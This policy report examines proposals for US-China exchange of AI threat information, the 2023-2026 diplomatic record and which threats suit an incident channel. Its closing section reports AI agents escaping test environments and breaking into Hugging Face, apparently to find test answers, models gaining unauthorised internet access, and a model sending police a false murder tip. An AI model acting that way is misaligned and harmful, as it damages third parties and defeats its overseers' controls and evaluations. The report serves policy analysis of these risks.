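# US-China Cooperation on Sharing AI Threat Information: Precedents, Obstacles and Proposals

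## What AI threat information is and why rivals might exchange it

AI threat information is information that helps others detect, prevent or respond to harm done with or by an AI system. It ranges from a paragraph on how fraudsters use chatbots to the details of an unfixed flaw. American AI companies already share some of it with each other. In talks with China in September 2026, Washington proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as SecurityWeek reported in *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). The two governments agreed to continue their talks on AI safety, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

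Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model made in the United States to break into hospitals in both countries, copy patient records and demand a ransom. In the first hours, health officials on each side want to know how to recognize the intrusion on a network so that other hospitals can block it. The security services want to know whether the other government is behind it. Within days, investigators want the accounts, payments and servers that lead to the group. Weeks later, regulators ask why the model's safeguards failed and whether other models would fail the same way. Neither country can answer all of these questions from its own files, because the American developer has the account records, while Chinese hospitals and their network security firms have the traces of the break-ins in China.

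Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that the American security firm CrowdStrike documented four groups that ran attacks in 2026 with AI agents, models that make decisions and execute commands themselves. One of the groups targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. It combined Claude models from the American company Anthropic with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED.

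The hospital attack is a case of misuse, meaning that someone deliberately used an AI system to cause harm. The term "AI incident" is broader and covers any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through misuse or through its own unintended actions. A commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing cites an example without misuse, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, uses a narrower definition that includes only events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes near misses and slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually decays.

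### Six kinds of information

The table lists kinds of information from least to most sensitive, with examples from the imagined hospital attack. In the table, an indicator is a technical trace, such as an account pattern or a file signature, that a defender can use to recognise an attack. A notification is a formal message from one government telling the other that an incident has happened or is under way.

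| Kind | Example | Who usually has it first |
|---|---|---|
| General description of a threat | Extortion groups now use AI agents to search hospital networks | AI companies and security firms |
| Pattern of attempted misuse | Many new accounts ask a model for help in sorting stolen patient records | AI companies |
| Indicator | The signature of the malicious file, or the address of the server that controls it | Security firms, victims, AI companies |
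| Notification of a live incident | Forty hospitals are offline and the attack is spreading | Victims, then their government |
| Test result on a model's dangerous abilities | A model can break into a typical hospital network unaided | AI companies and government testers |
| Unpatched weakness | A flaw in hospital software, or in a model's safeguards, that has no fix yet | Whoever found it, which may be an intelligence service |

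The order follows what a hostile recipient could do with the information. General descriptions reveal almost nothing new, because companies already publish them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers eight months of operations that the company acted against. Patterns of misuse are more sensitive. Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* proposes that the two countries exchange the type of activity, examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and who might be involved. A prompt that got past a safeguard helps defenders, but it also shows others how to get past it. A list of suspicious patterns also reveals what a company watches for.

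A different drawback of indicators is that they become outdated. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. If a file signature takes a week to pass through two foreign ministries, it may no longer match any malware in use when it arrives.

A notification that an incident has occurred reveals that the sender has been harmed. Test results are usually more sensitive because they show how advanced a country's models are. An unpatched weakness is usually the most sensitive because it can be used as a weapon until someone repairs it. This ranking is rough, since news that a power grid is failing could be far more sensitive than a test result on last year's model.

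American companies already exchange some of the more sensitive threat information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. They have since shared collections of jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards), according to the forum's progress report *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use what they get only for listed safety and security purposes. This sharing is good evidence that competitors can sort such information into workable categories, but weak evidence that rival governments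 could exchange it, since neither could enforce a limit on how the other used the information, or check that the other kept to it.

### Why governments often learn second

Misuse of a commercial model happens on the developer's servers, and the developer's staff read the logs. Anthropic says that in each of its cases it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which the company itself decides. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no logs of what a criminal does with a copy on a rented machine, so a victim or a security firm is likely to know first. CrowdStrike was lucky to be able to study its four groups. Bot Mutiny notes that it could do so because all four had left their servers open to the internet.

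Intelligence services hold material on foreign groups and states, and they guard it closely because a detailed warning can reveal its source. Regulators have only what they receive under laws or agreements. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees a security assessment of models before release, according to Elmgren and Koh. But holding information does not guarantee the ability to act on it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both capitals the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while the officials with authority lack the capacity to evaluate the models.

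*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that governments without early information from AI developers end up playing catch-up and may then overreact. A government also cannot share with a rival what its own companies have not told it. One American idea would avoid this problem by asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, The Jerusalem Post reported in *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

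### Three purposes that public debate mixes up

People who debate "sharing AI threats with China" often mean different activities. Some mean routine warnings about third parties, especially non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Chan proposes exchanging patterns of misuse in this way. He expects the exchange to help agencies and companies build countermeasures, and to reveal cross-border activity that neither country would notice alone. He adds that the two governments have done similar work on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, "albeit to a limited degree". Such exchange is continuous, mostly dull work for specialists, and it depends on the recipient using the information.

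Crisis communication, by contrast, is meant to keep one government from misreading the other while something is going wrong. Chan gives the example of spoofing, in which a group attacks one country and disguises the attack so that it seems to come from the other. A crisis can also start without an attacker. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from an AI chatbot, and aircraft were already in the air when a closer review caught it. Feng (2026) relays the story from CNN in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, written for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Exchanging indicators about criminals would not have helped in this case, but a quick question about the cargo might have,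 if the Americans had been willing to ask it and to believe the answer.

Supporters of a crisis channel disagree about attribution, the judgement of who was responsible for an attack or incident. In Hass and Chan's interview, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Chan wants an emergency hotline to help "clarify attribution". Elmgren and Koh would confine their channel to technical facts and leave hostile acts attributed to a state to other mechanisms. They also prefer "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a duty owed to a regulator. Their version looks easier to sustain because no message has to contain an accusation, but it omits part of what a frightened government most wants to hear. That loss may be smaller than it seems, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility, and technical details that the recipient can check against its own logs are more useful than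 a denial.

The United States and China can exchange safety practices even when no incident has occurred. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, suggests that the two countries compare methods of red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its faults, in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the official talks to a modest exchange of technical best practice, with nothing to negotiate. Methods are much less sensitive than results, since engineers can explain how they test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology without revealing how their latest model performed.

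Confusing these activities can discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will sensibly share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Diplomats would likewise have an incentive to stop making casual remarks if those remarks might count as formal notifications. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* therefore lists routine information sharing, notification procedures and review after an incident as separate functions, alongside work on shared definitions.

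### The case for exchange and the case against it

The main argument for exchange is that attackers and AI models cross borders, but evidence of misuse stays where it was recorded. In the Argentine case, Anthropic could in principle see what the group asked of Claude, but not what it asked of DeepSeek's model. A group that finds one country's models too restrictive can also switch to the other's, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Because American and Chinese labs make the vast majority of the top models, these two governments could prevent more of this switching than any others. Another argument, from Hass and Chan's interview, is that exchange doesn't require broad trust, because both countries are potential targets. Chinese participants in the same discussions largely agree. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, denies that preventing such harm is a concession to a rival. Zheng Lefeng, in another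 reply, accepts the case for exchange but thinks two countries are too few, because malicious users will look for the least regulated system wherever it is.

The argument against exchanging threat information is that it can help the rival, who may be one of the attackers. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on high-value targets by a group that the firm links to China and whose tools include DeepSeek. Sending Beijing the indicators from that campaign could tell the attackers which tools to replace. Chinese officials also have reason to say less in AI talks with the US. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former US officials recommend the talks to Americans as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

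The strength of the objection depends on the information. It is a nearly decisive reason not to share unpatched vulnerabilities, but it barely applies to a warning that a ransomware gang is attacking hospitals in both countries. The hardest cases are those in which the gang might be working for a state. Skill used to be a clue, since elaborate campaigns required a state's staff and money. Anthropic's investigators no longer consider it a reliable one, because AI lets a single operator run campaigns that until recently would have taken many skilled people. It is therefore getting harder to limit an exchange to threats from third parties, and each government will have to decide when a sound warning is worth the risk of tipping off an opponent.

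Rivals have long made limited arrangements despite such doubts. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. A typical example is advance notice of a military exercise, since a neighbour that knows the date is less likely to mistake the exercise for an invasion. Such measures remove no weapons and do not require either side to think well of the other. The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose, which is voluntary and has no enforceable commitments, is a measure of this kind. Routine warnings about criminals require more cooperation, because they achieve nothing unless the recipient acts on them.

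Much of the thinking about these arrangements comes from Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's CISS have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, and the exchange between Chan, Qi and Zheng came out of it. Brookings, in *From Geneva* (2026), credits the survival of these talks to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", and values them as a place to test ideas before governments have settled their positions. Experts in these talks can work out what should go into a notification, which only a government can send.

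## What the United States and China have agreed, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold official talks on AI in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. According to the White House, the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and make those systems safer. The leaders set no date for the talks and named no specific risks, and their officials did not meet until six months later.

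American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the delegations were badly matched. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Both specialized in technology policy and could discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The Chinese team included officials from several ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who managed relations with the United States as a whole as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The US government had said in advance that it would not negotiate over its technology restrictions. The Chinese delegation objected to them anyway, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two governments published separate accounts and announced no second round, and none took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

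The mismatch helps explain why the first meeting produced so little, but not so much why there was no second, since either government could have sent different people. The dispute over technology restrictions and the American election that November probably did more to stall the talks, though neither government gave a reason. A mismatch would do more damage in an incident channel than it did in Geneva, because the split the Asia Society found between expertise and authority could delay the response to an urgent alert.

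Biden and Xi made a more definite commitment at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. This had been US policy since 2022, but the statement was new for China. The commitment is not legally binding, and neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. It also covers only the final decision. If a faulty AI system misread radar data and led a general to recommend a launch, a human could still give the order without breaking the commitment. The leaders did not agree to exchange information about such faults.

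### Trump and Xi start again

The talks resumed under President Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported during the summit that the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The plan was closer to an exchange of threat information than anything agreed under Biden. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested because the United States was ahead.

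The Chinese account was much less detailed. Five days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the protocol, and neither does the agreement that the governments published in September. In the following months, Beijing continued to confirm Bessent's specific announcements only in general terms. The public record does not show whether Chinese officials publish less or Bessent described American hopes as joint plans.

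Bessent proposed a notification mechanism on 20 September 2026 in New York, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. He and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's headquarters. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented the mechanism as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but no Chinese official commented on the alert proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not settle when, where or in what format.

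On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This mechanism is the regular series of tariff negotiations, and the New York meeting was its eighth round. China had thus moved AI talks from the diplomats who went to Geneva to the officials who handle trade.

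This arrangement fixes one fault of the Geneva talks, since the officials on both sides now hold similar jobs and meet often. Both governments also want the trade talks to continue, which gives the AI talks some protection. But neither Bessent nor He runs an agency that tests AI models or responds to cyberattacks, so they can more easily agree to create an alert channel than operate one. The AI talks could also become a bargaining chip, or lapse if the trade talks break down.

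### One agreement in two texts

The White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese government released its own list of results the next day, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each statement has three sentences on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. As the summit ended, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had noted the lack of a formal AI agreement. Because the two statements are parallel announcements and not a signed document, small differences in their wording matter more.

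The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Trump prefers it because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

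Trump's explanation makes it much more likely that "SI" is only a new name for AI, in which case the two channels have the same scope. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition almost nothing that has happened so far would count as an SI incident. The criminals CrowdStrike caught in 2026, for example, were using models anyone could buy or download. A single agreed definition would still be useful before an official has to decide, during an attack, whether the channel applies.

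The texts also differ on when the next exchange will happen. The White House promised it "by November 2026", which would have allowed a meeting in October, and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". A more important uncertainty is what counts as an exchange. According to the Korea Times, the White House probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for November in Shenzhen. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a separate dialogue on AI scheduled for that month. If the Korea Times is right, a conversation between the presidents would keep the promise, even if no specialists took part.

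A third difference is that the White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, whereas in the Chinese version they "agree on the establishment" of it. In both texts, the governments have only agreed to set up the incident channel.

Neither text contains a reporting threshold, meaning an agreed level of seriousness above which one government should notify the other. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what kind of notice each government would give. The Chinese list is more concrete about drug cooperation, which already had results, than about AI cooperation, which was only planned. According to the list, the two countries' police and anti-drug agencies jointly solved several cases and caught dozens of suspects.

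In the Chinese text, the two militaries also promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The text does not connect this memorandum to the AI channel, though some incidents would fall under both. If an AI agent broke into a military network, for example, the officials who received the first report would have to choose between the civilian and military lines, or use both and risk sending two different accounts.

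Xi had gone somewhat further in person than the published text, which mentions only "risks and benefits". On 24 September he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and together guard against the misuse of AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump accepted the alert system but said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert system suits that position well because a government can pass on news of a failure without restricting what its companies build.

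On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Guo answered that China wanted to keep talking with the United States but considered the United Nations the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

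Bessent gave the fullest official description of the incident channel in a dinner speech on 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

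*Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) paraphrases Bessent as describing a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". The phrase most naturally refers to the models of the country that sends the alert. If Bessent meant it that way, the channel is narrower than the published texts suggest. In the hospital attack imagined earlier, the United States would alert China because the criminals used an American model. China would have no such reason to report what its hospitals had found on their networks, although other hospitals would need that information.

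Open-weight models make this reading harder to apply. If a criminal runs a downloaded Chinese model on a rented machine in Ohio, American investigators would probably learn of it before anyone in China did. A channel for sharing threat information would have to let either country report incidents it notices, whoever made the model. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, since he used the phrase in a dinner speech, not a legal text.

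It is also unclear how much of this China has accepted. Bessent said he "expected" the exchange on testing and human judgement, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) notes that the Chinese summary from September mentions neither subject. Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covers his general aims for the dialogue but leaves out testing and the alert channel. The omission of the channel cannot mean much, because the Chinese government had itself announced the channel. According to the report, Bessent also said that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, seven weeks after the White House had called it established.

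### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They were friendly in public despite new American restrictions on AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Trump and Xi took different positions on rules for AI. Trump said at the APEC gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has Trump calling for cooperation too, but describes no specific safety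 mechanism. The two positions leave room for an incident channel, because Trump objected to global rules and a channel between two governments needs only procedures that both accept.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is narrower and might not cover a drone choosing a target, which the first would.

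The Shenzhen agreement covers far more decisions than the Lima commitment but is much less well documented. Both governments published the Lima commitment. The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is an American minister's recollection on television, and the nearest Chinese equivalent is Xi's general call for human control. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds still counts as involved. Until Beijing confirms a text, other governments have good reason to treat the agreement as a statement of intent. A firmer version would help an incident channel, because a government alerted to a runaway military system will want to know whether a person ordered the action.

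In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them in cyberattacks. He thought the best defence was for the United States to keep its lead. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the military agreement, which in his view had nothing to do with competition.

### Where things stand in early December

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. According to EconoTimes, two days before the Shenzhen meeting the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. If the presidents' own meeting counted as the exchange, the promise was kept, but the meeting produced no published result on incident alerts. If the promise was for a meeting of officials, no date, place or list of participants has been confirmed, though officials may have met without announcing it.

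The record is clearer for the Board of Trade, which the two governments put into operation at the same September summit to negotiate tariff cuts. Ng reported an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. This could explain slower progress in the AI talks, but it does not show that they have stopped.

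It is also unknown whether the incident channel is working. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something to be set up. A week later EconoTimes found that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. A basic channel, such as a pair of telephone numbers and email addresses, could exist without any of this being public. But a private channel would be of little use to a hospital or an AI company that doesn't know whom to tell.

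Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists two tasks for that meeting, finishing the tariff cuts and deciding what happens to the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. It lists nothing on AI. The presidents could still announce progress on AI there, since both have raised it at each of their meetings since May, but no public plan commits them to doing so.

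The table lists the main commitments. Its second column shows which ones both governments have published and which only American officials or reporters have described.

| Commitment | Who has made or described it | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Both governments | How to check it, and whether it limits AI systems that advise commanders |
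| A protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting powerful models (Beijing, May 2026) | Reported during the summit, absent from the September texts | Whether it exists, and what it would require |
| AI Dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Both governments | Participants, agenda and how often they meet |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments; only Bessent has described prompt alerts | Staffing, reporting threshold, deadline for an alert and duties after it |
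| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | Both militaries, according to the Chinese text | Date of signature, and how it relates to the incident channel |
| Exchange of practices for testing models and keeping human judgement in command (November 2026) | Bessent, as an expectation | Which agencies and models, and whether China agrees |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent, describing an agreement between Trump and Xi | The text, which decisions it covers and what "involved" means |

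## Choosing which threats to cover

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not said which ones. Some serious dangers are poor subjects for such warnings, because the recipient could do nothing about them or might be causing them. A threat is a good candidate for the list if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Can both countries be victims? A government that expects to suffer from a threat has a reason to send warnings about it and to read the ones it gets.
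- Are both governments unlikely to be behind it? Otherwise the warning may go to the attacker.
- Would a warning let the recipient do something, such as block a server or stop a payment?
- Can the sender give the warning without revealing much about its sources, its weaknesses or its best models?

The table applies the questions to five classes of threat.

| Threat | Both can be victims? | Both governments unlikely culprits? | Warning lets the recipient act? | Sender reveals little? |
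|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by criminals | Yes: gangs attack hospitals and firms in any country | Mostly: some gangs have official protection | Yes, for some days: defenders can block the gang's tools and servers | Yes, unless the warning describes an unpatched flaw |
| AI-enabled fraud | Yes: scam centres rob people in both countries | Mostly: corrupt local officials are the greater worry | Yes: banks and platforms can freeze accounts | Yes, apart from personal data |
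| AI agents acting outside their instructions | Yes: an agent can attack any network it can reach | Yes if a company runs the agent, doubtful if an army does | Yes, if someone traces the agent in time | Partly: the warning exposes a lab's failure and its model's abilities |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes: epidemics cross borders | Mostly: a novice is unlikely to work for a state | Partly: a suspicious order can be stopped, a general worry cannot | Partly: details could teach others or expose a source |
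| State operations | Yes, often at each other's hands | No | No: the recipient may be the attacker and would hide its tracks | No: the warning shows what the victim can detect |

Fraud gets some of the best marks but is probably the least dangerous of the five threats. The questions measure only how easily two rivals could exchange warnings, so governments also have to weigh how much harm a threat could do. Biological weapons should stay on the list despite their weaker marks because of the harm they could cause.

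### Criminal attacks and fraud

Much of the public evidence on AI-assisted crime comes from the companies whose models the criminals use. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one cybercriminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The Argentine campaign that CrowdStrike documented was similar in size.

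Companies publish only the attacks they caught and chose to describe, so these two cases don't establish how common such attacks are. They do show why warnings would help. A gang often reuses its tools and servers, so later targets can block what the first victims recorded. Such a warning also reveals little about the sender, since it mostly describes the gang's equipment.

Anthropic's 2025 report also described a Telegram bot that used Claude to help with romance scams and had more than 10,000 users a month. The US Treasury has estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations based in Southeast Asia, though it did not separate scams that used AI. Chinese police have pursued the same industry for years because it robs Chinese citizens too. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS,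 includes AI-enabled fraud among the subjects on which the two governments could cooperate.

Fraud is a good subject for routine exchange because a bank can freeze an account within minutes of a warning. The drawback is that sharing a list of suspicious accounts compromises privacy. The list contains names and bank details, and some of the people on it will be victims whose accounts were used by criminals.

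### Criminals with state protection

Criminal groups with government connections are the hard case. In September 2020, US prosecutors announced charges against five Chinese nationals over the hacking of more than 100 companies and other organisations. The alleged crimes included espionage and ordinary theft. According to the prosecutors, one of the men told a colleague that his connections to China's Ministry of State Security would protect him unless something very big happened.

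The effect of a warning about such a gang depends on who protects the gang. A local official who takes its money may be acting against his own government's wishes, and a warning to the capital could bring the gang down. If a security service chooses the gang's targets, the same warning goes to the attackers. The sender will often not know which is the case. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, cautions that state and non-state activity are not insulated from each other, since companies, researchers and individual developers often work between the two.

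A government that suspects that officials are protecting the gang can reduce the risk by sending only the defensive advice and withholding the rest of the warning. Defensive advice still works if the gang reads it, because a hospital that has repaired a weakness is safe from that attack even if the gang knows about the repair. Details meant for catching the gang, such as the name behind a payment account, become useless once somebody tips it off. Even if the government shares only defensive advice, the gang learns that someone has noticed it and may change its tools.

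The governments could also define the entries on their list by target, so that neither has to name a culprit. In the first hours of an attack, investigators usually can't tell a criminal from a spy. An entry for "criminal cyberattacks" would force them to decide which it was before sending a notification, but an entry for "AI-enabled attacks on hospitals" would not. If the recipient turned out to be the attacker, it would learn little from being told that hospitals were offline. Qi suggests concentrating on specific high-risk uses of AI, including attacks on health care networks and core financial systems, and Xiao wants the two governments to identify protected categories of critical infrastructure.

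### State operations

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings two months later, attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to automate attacks on roughly 30 organisations, only a few of which succeeded. Anthropic closed the accounts it found, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Chinese officials responded as they usually do to such reports, saying that China opposes hacking and that accusers should produce evidence. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) calls the case "a real precedent" for the talks.

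The suspicion is mutual. In June 2026 TechCrunch reported that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working at the agency. The same commentary points out that officials in Beijing can also read that report. Neither government will notify the other of its own operations.

In the espionage case, the useful warnings went to the victims and then to the public, and Anthropic did not need a channel to Beijing to send either. The two governments could still agree not to attack certain targets, but that would be a rule of conduct requiring separate negotiation. Operations by other countries fit the test a little better, though Washington and Beijing both have partners they would not want to expose.

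### AI agents acting outside their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Some of the AI agents got out of their closed test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found in its technical report that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained some of its internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind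 that OpenAI has found from its models.

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, after reporting it to law enforcement. It still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

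OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its test on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Its staff had found stolen login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI made the matter public on 21 July. A week later, it said it was notifying the owners of other services where its models had used exposed login details, according to updates to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026).

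OpenAI could have acted much earlier on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. After a more serious compromise of its own systems in early July, OpenAI shut down the affected service and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

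If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese investigators would have had evidence of an attack by AI agents from 16 to 20 July, perhaps including an American lab's server name. The US government could not have explained the attack because OpenAI did not yet understand it. Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A question from Beijing, passed quickly to OpenAI, might have settled the matter sooner. In the actual incident, the two companies needed only a few indicators to see that they were investigating the same event.

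Anthropic's disclosures involve less damage but some longer delays. On 30 July it described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August it discovered records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

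Government testers have had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and found that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October.

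On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes the real-world impact as minimal. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency. In one case a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) says the tip arrived on 18 July, and *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) says Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

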